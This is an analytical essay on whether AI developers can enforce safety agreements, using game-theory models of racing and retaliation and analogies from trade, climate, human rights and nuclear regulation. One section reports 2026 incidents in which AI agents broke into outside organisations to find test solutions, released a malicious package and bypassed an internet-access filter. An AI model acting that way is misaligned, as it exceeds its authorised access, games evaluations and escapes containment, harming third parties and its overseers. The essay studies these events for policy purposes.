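Some developers would probably follow a rival that dropped a safety practice, and most of them would probably do so to avoid a disadvantage. This might still deter the rival (B), since a lead that the follower (A) will soon erase is worth less. But it can deter B only if B dislikes A dropping the practice and believes that its own behaviour will decide whether A does so.

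The second condition is harder to meet when there are more developers. Under Anthropic's old exception, one developer's carelessness could justify lower safeguards. If a third developer, C, had already been careless, B could expect A to lower its safeguards whatever B did, so B would gain nothing by being careful. Under the newer promises, B's good behaviour may lead A to strengthen its safeguards only if every other close competitor also behaves well.

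Marginal-risk reasoning also weakens the punishment itself. When A's safeguards prevent little extra danger, A can drop them at little risk to itself, but doing so also harms B less. When own risk was 4 in the game, retaliation lowered B's score by 8, of which 3 was lost business and 5 was the danger from A's models. Suppose the practice is a misuse safeguard, and B's unprotected model already gives attackers most of what they want. If A drops its own safeguard, the extra danger to B might be only 1. Retaliation then lowers B's score by 4, and permanent retaliation deters B only if B's discount factor is at least 1/4, up from 1/8.

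If A responded to B's defection by dropping an anti-scheming practice, B would have more to fear, but A would also take on a danger that B's defection had not reduced. Whether A would follow still depends on how seriously it takes scheming. Nothing in Anthropic's policy suggests that it would weaken its safeguards against misaligned models to punish a competitor. A careless rival mainly risks losing the stronger safeguards that Anthropic might otherwise have adopted, and Anthropic expects to meet the standard anyway where those safeguards concern misaligned models.

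## Does a developer's own interest in safety make enforcement unnecessary?

Anthropic has an obvious motive to guard against misaligned models whatever its competitors do, because a scheming model would do some of its first work inside the company. If every developer acted on that motive, an agreement on anti-scheming practices would hardly need a penalty. But a practice can be worthwhile for the industry and the public even when the developer that has to follow it benefits too little to adopt it on its own.

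### The gap between private and shared interests

In the two-developer game, a developer deciding alone keeps the practice only if its own risk exceeds the safety cost plus the competitive shift. If A and B decided together, they would also count the danger each creates for the other, so they would keep the practice whenever own risk plus shared risk exceeded the safety cost. The competitive shift would not affect their joint decision, because B wins only what A loses.

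With a safety cost of 2, a competitive shift of 3 and a shared risk of 5, a developer deciding alone keeps the practice only if its own risk is above 5. Both developers would be better off if both kept it, even if own risk were 0. So when own risk is between 0 and 5, self-interest leads both to drop it.

The public usually has an even stronger reason to want the practice. The practice would give customers a slightly worse model. But own risk and shared risk include only harm to AI developers, and a scheming model could also harm hospitals, banks or governments that have no stake in either company.

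Most industries have ways of narrowing this gap. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts make manufacturers pay for injuries, and regulators set minimum standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that such pressures explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too profit from reaching the market early. The paper expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and the developer may not know either. Scheming is an extreme case, because a model that successfully hides its aims will look safe to both.

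### When would firms hold back without a government?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms develop AI, and each can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant rate g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

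Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so two firms that advance together both earn more. They compare racing, which means developing at full speed forever, with pacing. Under pacing, firms advance together at speed g once they are level and on the threshold, and a firm slightly ahead may wait for the other to catch up.

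The danger of racing rises as the firms move past the threshold, so the paper summarises it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

Suppose both firms are on the threshold. If they race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they accept the hazard. Both prefer racing if the effective hazard is below that figure.

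The other cutoff applies to a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g for a while, it avoids the danger for that time. But because its rival does not slow down, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, more than it would if both slowed. It therefore prefers to keep racing unless the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

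| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, between the cutoffs. Per unit of its current profit, each firm on the threshold would earn 0.4 if both paced permanently and about 0.345 if both raced permanently. Both therefore prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. If the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader earns about 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced. By the paper's formulas, it would earn about 0.370 if the rival also paced once they were level.

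If a firm in this position expects its rival to race, its best response is to race too, so each firm can credibly threaten to race permanently if the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing.

Secrecy weakens the threat. In another version of the model, a new AI system becomes public and starts to affect profits and danger only after a delay. A firm can use the delay to build a lead that its rival never closes. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the example's other numbers stay the same, the threat deters secret racing only when the hidden lead would raise the cheating firm's profits by less than about 36%.

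Above the upper cutoff, the firms don't need the threat. Each can plan to develop at speed g whatever it sees its rival do, and neither gains by racing, however long it could hide doing so. Faster safety research can bring firms into this range. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 1/2 to 3/4 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, so pacing no longer depends on retaliation.

A hazard below the lower cutoff is low only relative to the profits from racing. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.4 would count as low, so the firms would race even though a disaster would then be certain eventually. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that the firms would lose in a disaster, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace over a wider range.

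The model applies only loosely to A and B's agreement. Its firms choose how fast to develop rather than how to train, and the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a firm that has fallen behind can race to catch up without adding to the danger. If A retaliated by letting its graders read its models' reasoning, it would add to the danger inside its own company. A threat to race is therefore easier to carry out than a threat to drop an anti-scheming practice.

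The result for high hazards is also less reassuring for A and B than for the firms in the model. In the model, a leading firm that slows to the threshold removes the whole danger for both firms, at least until its rival overtakes it. When A keeps the practice, it removes only some of the danger from its own AI models and none of the danger from B's. If the danger A controls is large enough, A will still keep the practice without any threat. But A will consider only that danger when it decides, and that may be a small part of the total.

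### How competition affects safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same rate however hard the firms compete. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, let competition affect that rate. Their firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed.

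When more than a certain number of firms compete, they race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The shared risk that usually gives developers a reason to cooperate therefore also makes abstaining alone look pointless.

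*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the gap between what labs do separately and what would suit them jointly. In its scenario, three labs compete during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the pace that maximised their joint profits, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

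Gan measures how much a month's delay must reduce danger before a lab accepts it. On a scale where one point is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe, labs deciding together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points, while a racing lab would require 8.3. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 make up for the wait itself, as they do for labs deciding together. The lab requires another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because a delay makes it less likely to win the market.

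These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan assumed how fast the labs race and then calculated how much the prize must depend on speed to produce that pace, which made it almost certain that competition for the prize would explain most of the difference. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the prize explained a little less than half of the difference in risk, averaged across two ways of dividing up that difference.

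A result about safety effort applies more directly to training practices. In the model, if every lab has to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs race faster because development has become less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% if the labs also agree on a pace. Developers that adopt an anti-scheming practice might likewise lose some of the added safety by moving faster.

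Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit speed, so Gan expects it could reduce the danger but would not slow the race.

Restraint by one company might still help. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down in response to a firm that convincingly commits to caution. The labs in Gan's model respond more weakly. If one of them slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

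Askell and colleagues had presented much of this argument in 2019 without a formal model. They named five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: the companies trust one another (high trust), they gain a lot if all are careful (shared upside), they lose a lot if none are (shared downside), each gains little by defecting (low advantage), and each loses little if it is the only one cooperating (low exposure).

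A developer's own risk helps meet two of these conditions, because it makes joint carelessness worse and defection less profitable. Shared risk also helps, but it hurts too, because it increases what a careful developer loses when its rival defects.

### What developers did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well agents exploit software flaws. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might have solutions to the test. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it.

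Hugging Face suffered the break-in, while OpenAI lost time. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. But OpenAI apparently did not expect investors to mind much. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

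Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

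OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools. It set no date for resuming and said it first had to be confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

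So developers sometimes slow down without a promise from their rivals to do the same. As far as is publicly known, no agreement required any of these pauses, and a company that cared only about its lead would have kept training. But the pauses of known length lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest run.

### Law, reputation or fear of the models?

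A company whose agents break into other people's computers has reason to stop them, even if it thinks scheming isn't real, because the victims may sue and regulators may investigate. The US Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). Some apparent self-restraint may therefore have been a response to possible government enforcement.

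The September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI was worried about the models themselves. An agent that consults a chatbot does little damage, but one that gets past a filter shows that the company cannot rely on its own containment. The Associated Press, however, linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The probing would have been embarrassing and legally awkward for OpenAI whatever it thought about its containment.

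OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring against AI accidents, points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product. It concludes that fierce competition should encourage developers to prevent many kinds of accident. It is more pessimistic about catastrophes, citing reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

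In all these cases, somebody could see the misbehaviour. Developers had less reason to act on the exposure of models' reasoning to graders, because the possible harm, a model learning to hide something, is harder to see. Anthropic takes scheming seriously, so it already had an interest in preventing its own accidental exposures, yet failed to take a precaution that seems to have required very little effort.

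That is a single case, and it looks like negligence rather than a decision to save money. A rival's threat would not have corrected an error that neither company knew about. Regular checks might have, and a developer may be more likely to run them if it has to prove its compliance to someone else.

### Can a developer slow down alone?

Some leaders of these companies say they cannot slow down alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI were among the leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Decoder. The statement asks the US government to support building tools for slowing AI development if necessary, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now.

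The signatories disagree about what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer that developers design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

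Two chief executives had been more direct in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

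These statements are consistent with the pauses later that year, because a company could accept a delay of a few weeks and still be right that a year's delay would hurt it too much. In Gan's model, three labs that are level each have a one in three chance of winning the market. A lab that falls two weeks behind the others still has a chance of about 32.5%. If it falls a year behind, its chance drops to about 17%.

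OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time, because each had discovered that its agents were attacking other organisations. Neither was therefore giving the other an unrestricted chance to get ahead. They might have acted differently if only one of them had had an incident.

A chief executive who says "we can't do this alone" may also be making a convenient argument. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that companies may support industry-wide rules because shared limits reduce the pressure on them to cut corners. Some critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors. These motives are a reason to give more weight to what developers have done, though they don't make the argument wrong.

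The burden of an anti-scheming practice lies somewhere between that of a brief pause and that of a long slowdown. If the practice takes a few weeks of engineering, events in 2026 suggest that a worried developer would adopt it even if others did not. But a practice that made every new model noticeably worse would be a permanent burden, and none of the 2026 pauses shows that a developer would accept one.

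### When the risk looks small, or the future short

A developer's interest in safety depends on how much danger it believes there is. Suppose one firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example thinks the hazard is a constant 0.4, while the other thinks it is 0.9. By its own estimate, the less worried firm would earn about 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from permanent pacing, so it has no interest in an agreement to pace. The more worried firm would like both to pace, but it will do better by racing if it expects its rival to race regardless, so one sceptical firm is enough to start a race that the other thinks is a mistake.

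Suspicion alone that a rival is reckless can have the same effect. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, two firms each decide when to stop developing, and each suspects that the other may be a firm that never stops. If trust is low enough, they race until disaster even when both would have been willing to stop. Faster monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. This problem disappears once monitoring is fast enough.

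A developer focused on the short term also has less interest in safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing if the danger grows as the race goes on, because a patient firm cares more about the worse hazards to come. The same is probably true of anti-scheming practices, because their drawbacks come during training, while much of the harm they prevent may come from later, more capable models. A company about to raise money or sell shares may give little weight to that harm.

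Even so, patience would not be enough. Gan's labs discount the future by only 3% a year, which is very patient for a technology company, and they still race. Askell and colleagues also noted that if AI progresses very quickly, developers may face a situation closer to a single round than a repeated game. A developer that expects one company to win decisively within two years has little use for a reputation that would take ten years to benefit it.

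### How much is there to win?

The strongest pressure against self-restraint is probably the belief that being first is worth almost anything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else, and describes a "suicide region" in which competition drives firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money overall. A developer in that region could believe everything its safety researchers say about scheming and still decide to speed up.

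The size of the prize is open to dispute, however. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis can both keep earning money, and companies that sell AI models have been able to do the same so far. Askell and colleagues noted that late entrants to a market often do better than the first company because they can learn from its research and mistakes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest once the added danger is also counted.

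Gan's results depend heavily on how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. If it helped half as much as in the main case, the labs would devote 8% of their computing power to research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it helped twice as much, they would devote 95% to research and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81%. Developers that came to believe the market had room for several of them would need less enforcement, even if they learned nothing new about scheming.

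### Harm to people outside the industry

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, which limits its own interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would destroy a developer worth $500 billion and do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. A practice that reduced the probability of the catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $50 million to the developer and $5 billion to everyone else. If the practice cost $500 million, the developer would lose money by adopting it, even though the benefit to others would be ten times the cost.

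Liability could make the developer care about some of that damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability would deter companies from deploying unsafe systems even where the danger is existential, because alignment failures could also cause smaller accidents. A developer that takes care to avoid the smaller accidents, whose damages it could afford to pay, would also reduce the chance of the larger ones. But this works only if the same precautions prevent both. A practice that targets only a rare, well-hidden aim in an AI system might do little to prevent the accidents that end up in court.

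Even a perfectly enforced agreement between developers would not make them account for the risk to outsiders. Suppose own risk is 0.5, shared risk is 1 and the safety cost is 2, while outsiders bear a further risk of 10. A and B would both be better off without the practice, because the safety cost exceeds their own and shared risk combined (1.5). Neither would therefore want to punish the other for dropping it.

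## How do other agreements hold when retaliation hurts the retaliator?

The most obvious penalty for breaking a trade or environmental agreement can also hurt whoever imposes it, as it would among AI developers. A country that answers an illegal tariff with its own tariff makes imports more expensive for its own people. A country that pollutes more because its neighbour has broken an environmental treaty suffers some of the extra pollution itself. Many of these agreements have still lasted for decades, often because the parties found something better than retaliation in kind.

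### Trade: tariffs that raise prices at home

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can rule that a member has broken its trade rules, but it can't fine the member or rewrite its laws. If the member ignores the ruling, the complaining country may ask permission to break some of its own promises in return, usually by raising tariffs on the offender's goods. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to roughly the value of the trade the complainant has lost.

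Drawing on his experience as an arbitrator, Anderson (2002) describes how retaliation hurts the complainant in *Peculiarities of retaliation in WTO dispute settlement*. A tariff high enough to keep out the offender's goods makes local buyers pay more or settle for something they like less. The tariff protects firms that compete with imports, so it doesn't help the exporters who originally lost sales. Developer A would at least win back some of its own customers by retaliating. A complainant can reduce its loss by putting tariffs on goods that it can easily buy elsewhere, but Anderson thinks it will still lose something.

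Very large economies may be an exception. If a country buys a big share of the world's steel, a tariff that reduces its purchases can push down the world price, so foreign producers bear part of the tariff's cost. The country may even gain overall if its trading partners don't respond. Breuss (2004) modelled four disputes between the European Union and the United States and found that retaliatory tariffs usually harmed the country imposing them, and that only large countries could win a trade war.

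Ecuador was not a large country in this sense. In 1999 a WTO panel found that the EU's revised banana import rules still discriminated against suppliers such as Ecuador. Ecuador asked to retaliate against $450 million of trade a year, but said tariffs on European goods would not be practicable or effective. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002), it wanted instead to restrict European wholesalers and to suspend protection for European sound recordings, industrial designs and geographical indications, which reserve names such as Champagne for producers in a particular region. The arbitrators accepted that Ecuador imported too few European goods for tariffs to be enough.

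In May 2000 Ecuador received permission to retaliate against the EU by up to $201.6 million, but it never did. The European Commission's *WT/DS27*, a summary of the case, records that the EU reached an understanding with Ecuador on 30 April 2001. Nineteen days earlier, the EU had reached one with the United States, which had already used its own permission to retaliate, for $191.4 million. The settlement with Ecuador is therefore weak evidence that its unused threat worked, since the American tariffs may have been the main reason the EU settled.

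Brazil had a better threat in its dispute over American cotton subsidies. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reports that WTO arbitrators issued awards totalling $830 million in August 2009 and allowed Brazil to retaliate against intellectual property and services as well as goods. (Other accounts give $147.4 million a year, probably because part of the award varied with the size of the subsidies.) If Brazil stopped honouring some American patents, its factories could copy American medicines and sell them to Brazilian patients for less. Foreign companies might then hesitate to invest in Brazil, but the immediate loss would fall mainly on the American patent owners.

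Brazil published a list of possible targets for retaliation but never had to use it. In June 2010 the United States agreed to pay a Brazilian cotton institute $12.3 million a month until Congress changed the subsidies, according to the Global Farmer Network's *WTO ‘Brazil Cotton’ Case Finally Settled*. The payments later stopped. In October 2014 the US agreed to a final payment of $300 million and tighter terms for one of its export credit programmes. In return, Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and accepted limits on bringing new cases. IATP, a farm policy group that disliked the settlement, pointed out that the US already owed $147 million of the $300 million. The threat brought Brazil a lot of money but didn't end American support for cotton.

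Retaliation in another sector doesn't help every small country. After the US restricted online gambling, Antigua and Barbuda won the right to ignore American copyrights and patents worth $21 million a year. Froese (2024), in *Negative Reciprocity*, explains that Antigua didn't dare use this right because it depends on American imports and feared antagonising its largest trading partner. The US had offered Antigua only about $2 million.

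Froese examined 26 disputes in which the WTO had authorised retaliation, including some where it then suspended the authorisation, and judged that retaliation or the threat of it helped to resolve 19. That count is generous because it includes cases where the threat was only one of several influences. Still, the cases show that countries can make a limited penalty hurt by choosing whom it affects. When the EU retaliated against American steel tariffs in 2018, it taxed Harley-Davidson motorcycles, which came from the home state of the Speaker of the House. Developer A can't choose whom to hurt if its only penalty is to drop a safety practice.

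### Environment: a threat that becomes too weak or too costly

A country that retaliates against a polluter by polluting more damages a resource that both share. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much cooperation the threat of such retaliation could support when no outside body can enforce a treaty. In one of his models, the signatories choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while every other country chooses what is best for itself. The treaty is self-enforcing if no signatory would gain by leaving and no other country would gain by joining.

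A simple version of the model has ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts adds 1 to every country's score, but cutting q units lowers the cutting country's own score by q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would lower its score. If all ten act alone, each scores 9.5 (10 − 0.5). If all ten sign a treaty, each cuts 10 units and scores 50 (100 − 50).

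Suppose one country leaves and goes back to cutting 1 unit. The other nine stop taking its interests into account and each reduce their own cuts from 10 units to 9. The threat to retaliate this way is credible because it is also their best response, but it is too weak to deter leaving. The country that left loses 18 because total cuts fall from 100 to 82, but it saves 49.5 by cutting less itself, which brings its score to 81.5.

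The other nine could instead threaten to abandon the treaty and cut only 1 unit each. This would deter anyone from leaving, because a country that left would score 9.5. But the nine would also score 9.5 each if they carried out the threat, compared with 41.5 if they kept the treaty without the tenth member. They would be tempted not to follow through, much as A would be tempted to accept B's apology.

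Repeating the calculation for smaller treaties shows that the largest stable one has three members, however many countries there are. With three members out of ten, each member scores 11.5 and each outsider 15.5, far below the 50 that each could have had. Barrett's more general version allows larger treaties, but only where countries have little to gain from cooperating. In both this model and a second one, a repeated game in which punishments have to be renegotiation-proof, he found that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

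This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. If the example had only three countries, a treaty among all three would barely hold. But a country that leaves the treaty only avoids the expense of cutting pollution, while a developer that drops a safety practice can also take its rivals' customers. Even a small group of developers might therefore need a stronger penalty.

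The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, penalized countries outside the treaty by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from those countries, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. Members also restricted imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They gave up some trade, but they didn't have to damage the ozone layer to punish outsiders. The restrictions also protected their manufacturers from foreign competitors that ignored the limits. As more countries joined, those outside lost access to more of the market, which made staying out less attractive.

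Trade restrictions were only part of the reason every country eventually joined. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting these chemicals would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if no other country followed. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and from 1990 richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals rather than producing more themselves, and foreign donors later helped pay to close its factories.

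The same penalty may be harder to use against greenhouse gases. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. Producing almost anything causes some emissions, so broad restrictions would disrupt much of the imposing countries' own trade. Under the Kyoto Protocol's milder penalty, a country that missed its first target had to make up the shortfall later, plus 30%. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw from the treaty.

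### Human rights: why one breach does not excuse another

If one government tortures its citizens, other governments gain nothing by torturing their own. They would do terrible harm at home and barely affect the first government. Retaliation in kind is therefore useless as compensation or deterrence. An AI developer that abandoned safety practices in retaliation would at least harm its rival.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a serious enough breach of a treaty can entitle the other parties to suspend or end it. Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals against them, so a state can't suspend those protections because another state violated them.

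The exception doesn't stop other governments from responding in other ways, such as cutting aid or restricting trade. An agreement between AI developers could work the same way. If B broke it, A would be allowed to impose some other penalty but not to drop the practice. A would then have no excuse for dropping the practice, but it might still do so if B had made the practice too expensive to keep.

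In war, retaliation in kind can hurt the enemy. A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the laws of war. Traditionally, reprisals had to be a last resort, follow a warning, remain proportionate and end when the enemy complied. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 banned reprisals against prisoners of war, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands. A 1977 protocol extended the ban to attacks on civilians more generally, but not every state accepts it. Britain ratified the protocol in 1998 but reserved a right to respond if an enemy deliberately attacked its civilians.

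In 1942, Germany accused Britain and Canada of tying up captured soldiers during raids, and shackled Allied prisoners, many of them Canadian. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return, which led to a violent struggle at a camp in Ontario. Britain and Canada stopped the shackling in December, but Germany continued until the following November. Neither the reprisal nor the decision to end it changed German behaviour quickly. The Allies also had to worry that any escalation would hurt their own captured soldiers.

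The threat of reprisals may still restrain armies. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow studied twentieth-century wars between states and found that when one side committed violations, the other tended to as well, especially if both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were also less likely to commit violations. The link between the two sides' violations could reflect a deliberate attempt to enforce the rules, but it could also reflect revenge, or wars so bitter that both sides behaved badly.

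Human rights treaties lack even that threat, and researchers disagree about how well they work. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared the records of 166 countries and found that those that had ratified treaties often behaved no better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes worse. Christopher Fariss later argued that monitors had become stricter over time, which made recent governments look worse than earlier ones. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture tended to have better records. This doesn't prove that the treaty improved their records, since governments that already intend to behave well may be more likely to ratify.

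In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons suggested that human rights treaties may work because a country's own citizens and judges enforce them. She found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People there had abuses to complain about and some chance of using a treaty in court or in politics, while nobody could enforce one in a stable dictatorship. For an AI company, the nearest equivalents would be employees or customers who could hold it to its promises. But they would need to know how the company trained its models, whereas victims of torture know what happened to them.

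### Nuclear power: inspectors from rival plants

American electric utilities faced a problem closer to the developers' own after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. No utility could protect itself by running its reactors more carelessly. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private organization through which they inspect one another's plants.

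INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other utilities, who watch operators at work and can recognize a badly run plant. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it has shared results with the industry's chief executives, so an executive with a failing plant had to face his peers. Joseph Rees described this pressure in his 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

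These inspections can be more demanding than the government's. The chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called them "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an article on INPO's difficulty recruiting new companies. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Camacho notes that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO was founded, but INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the utilities gained decades of experience.

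INPO can't close a plant or fine its owner, so part of its power comes from insurance. Insurers use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. The industry's own mutual insurer has offered lower premiums to plants with good INPO ratings. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal law strengthens the utilities' interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute.

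The government regulator, the NRC, makes the rest of the system more credible. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO spent years pressing the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to correct poor management, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Other utilities' disapproval seems to have mattered much more once Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactors.

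Good safety also saved the utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Research at MIT in 1998 found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A careful utility could therefore reduce its risk and sell more electricity, which made INPO's recommendations easier to accept.

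### Which case is most like AI?

The fields differ in how much retaliation in kind would hurt the retaliator, how much one party's breach endangers the others, and what other responses to a breach the parties have.

| Field | Own risk from copying the breach | Shared risk | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Higher prices at home, though a large economy may gain | Lost exports | Tariffs on chosen goods; suspension of patents or copyrights |
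| Environment | A share of the extra damage | High for global pollutants | Trade restrictions, financial help |
| Human rights and war | Severe harm to a state's own people, or further reprisals against its soldiers | Low for abuse at home, high in war | Courts, sanctions, domestic politics |
| Nuclear power | A more dangerous plant | High, through public opinion and shared liability | Inspections, insurance, regulation |

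Nuclear power most resembles AI, because a careless company in either industry endangers itself and the rest of the industry, and competitors that copied it would only add to the danger. So few utilities ran reactors that their executives also knew one another, as the heads of the main AI companies do.

But when the utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly, so a utility that spent less on safety couldn't use the savings to take its neighbour's customers. In the game's terms, their competitive shift was close to 0. They could also show one another how they ran their plants without giving away much of commercial value. AI developers that let rivals inspect their training might reveal the methods that make their models better.

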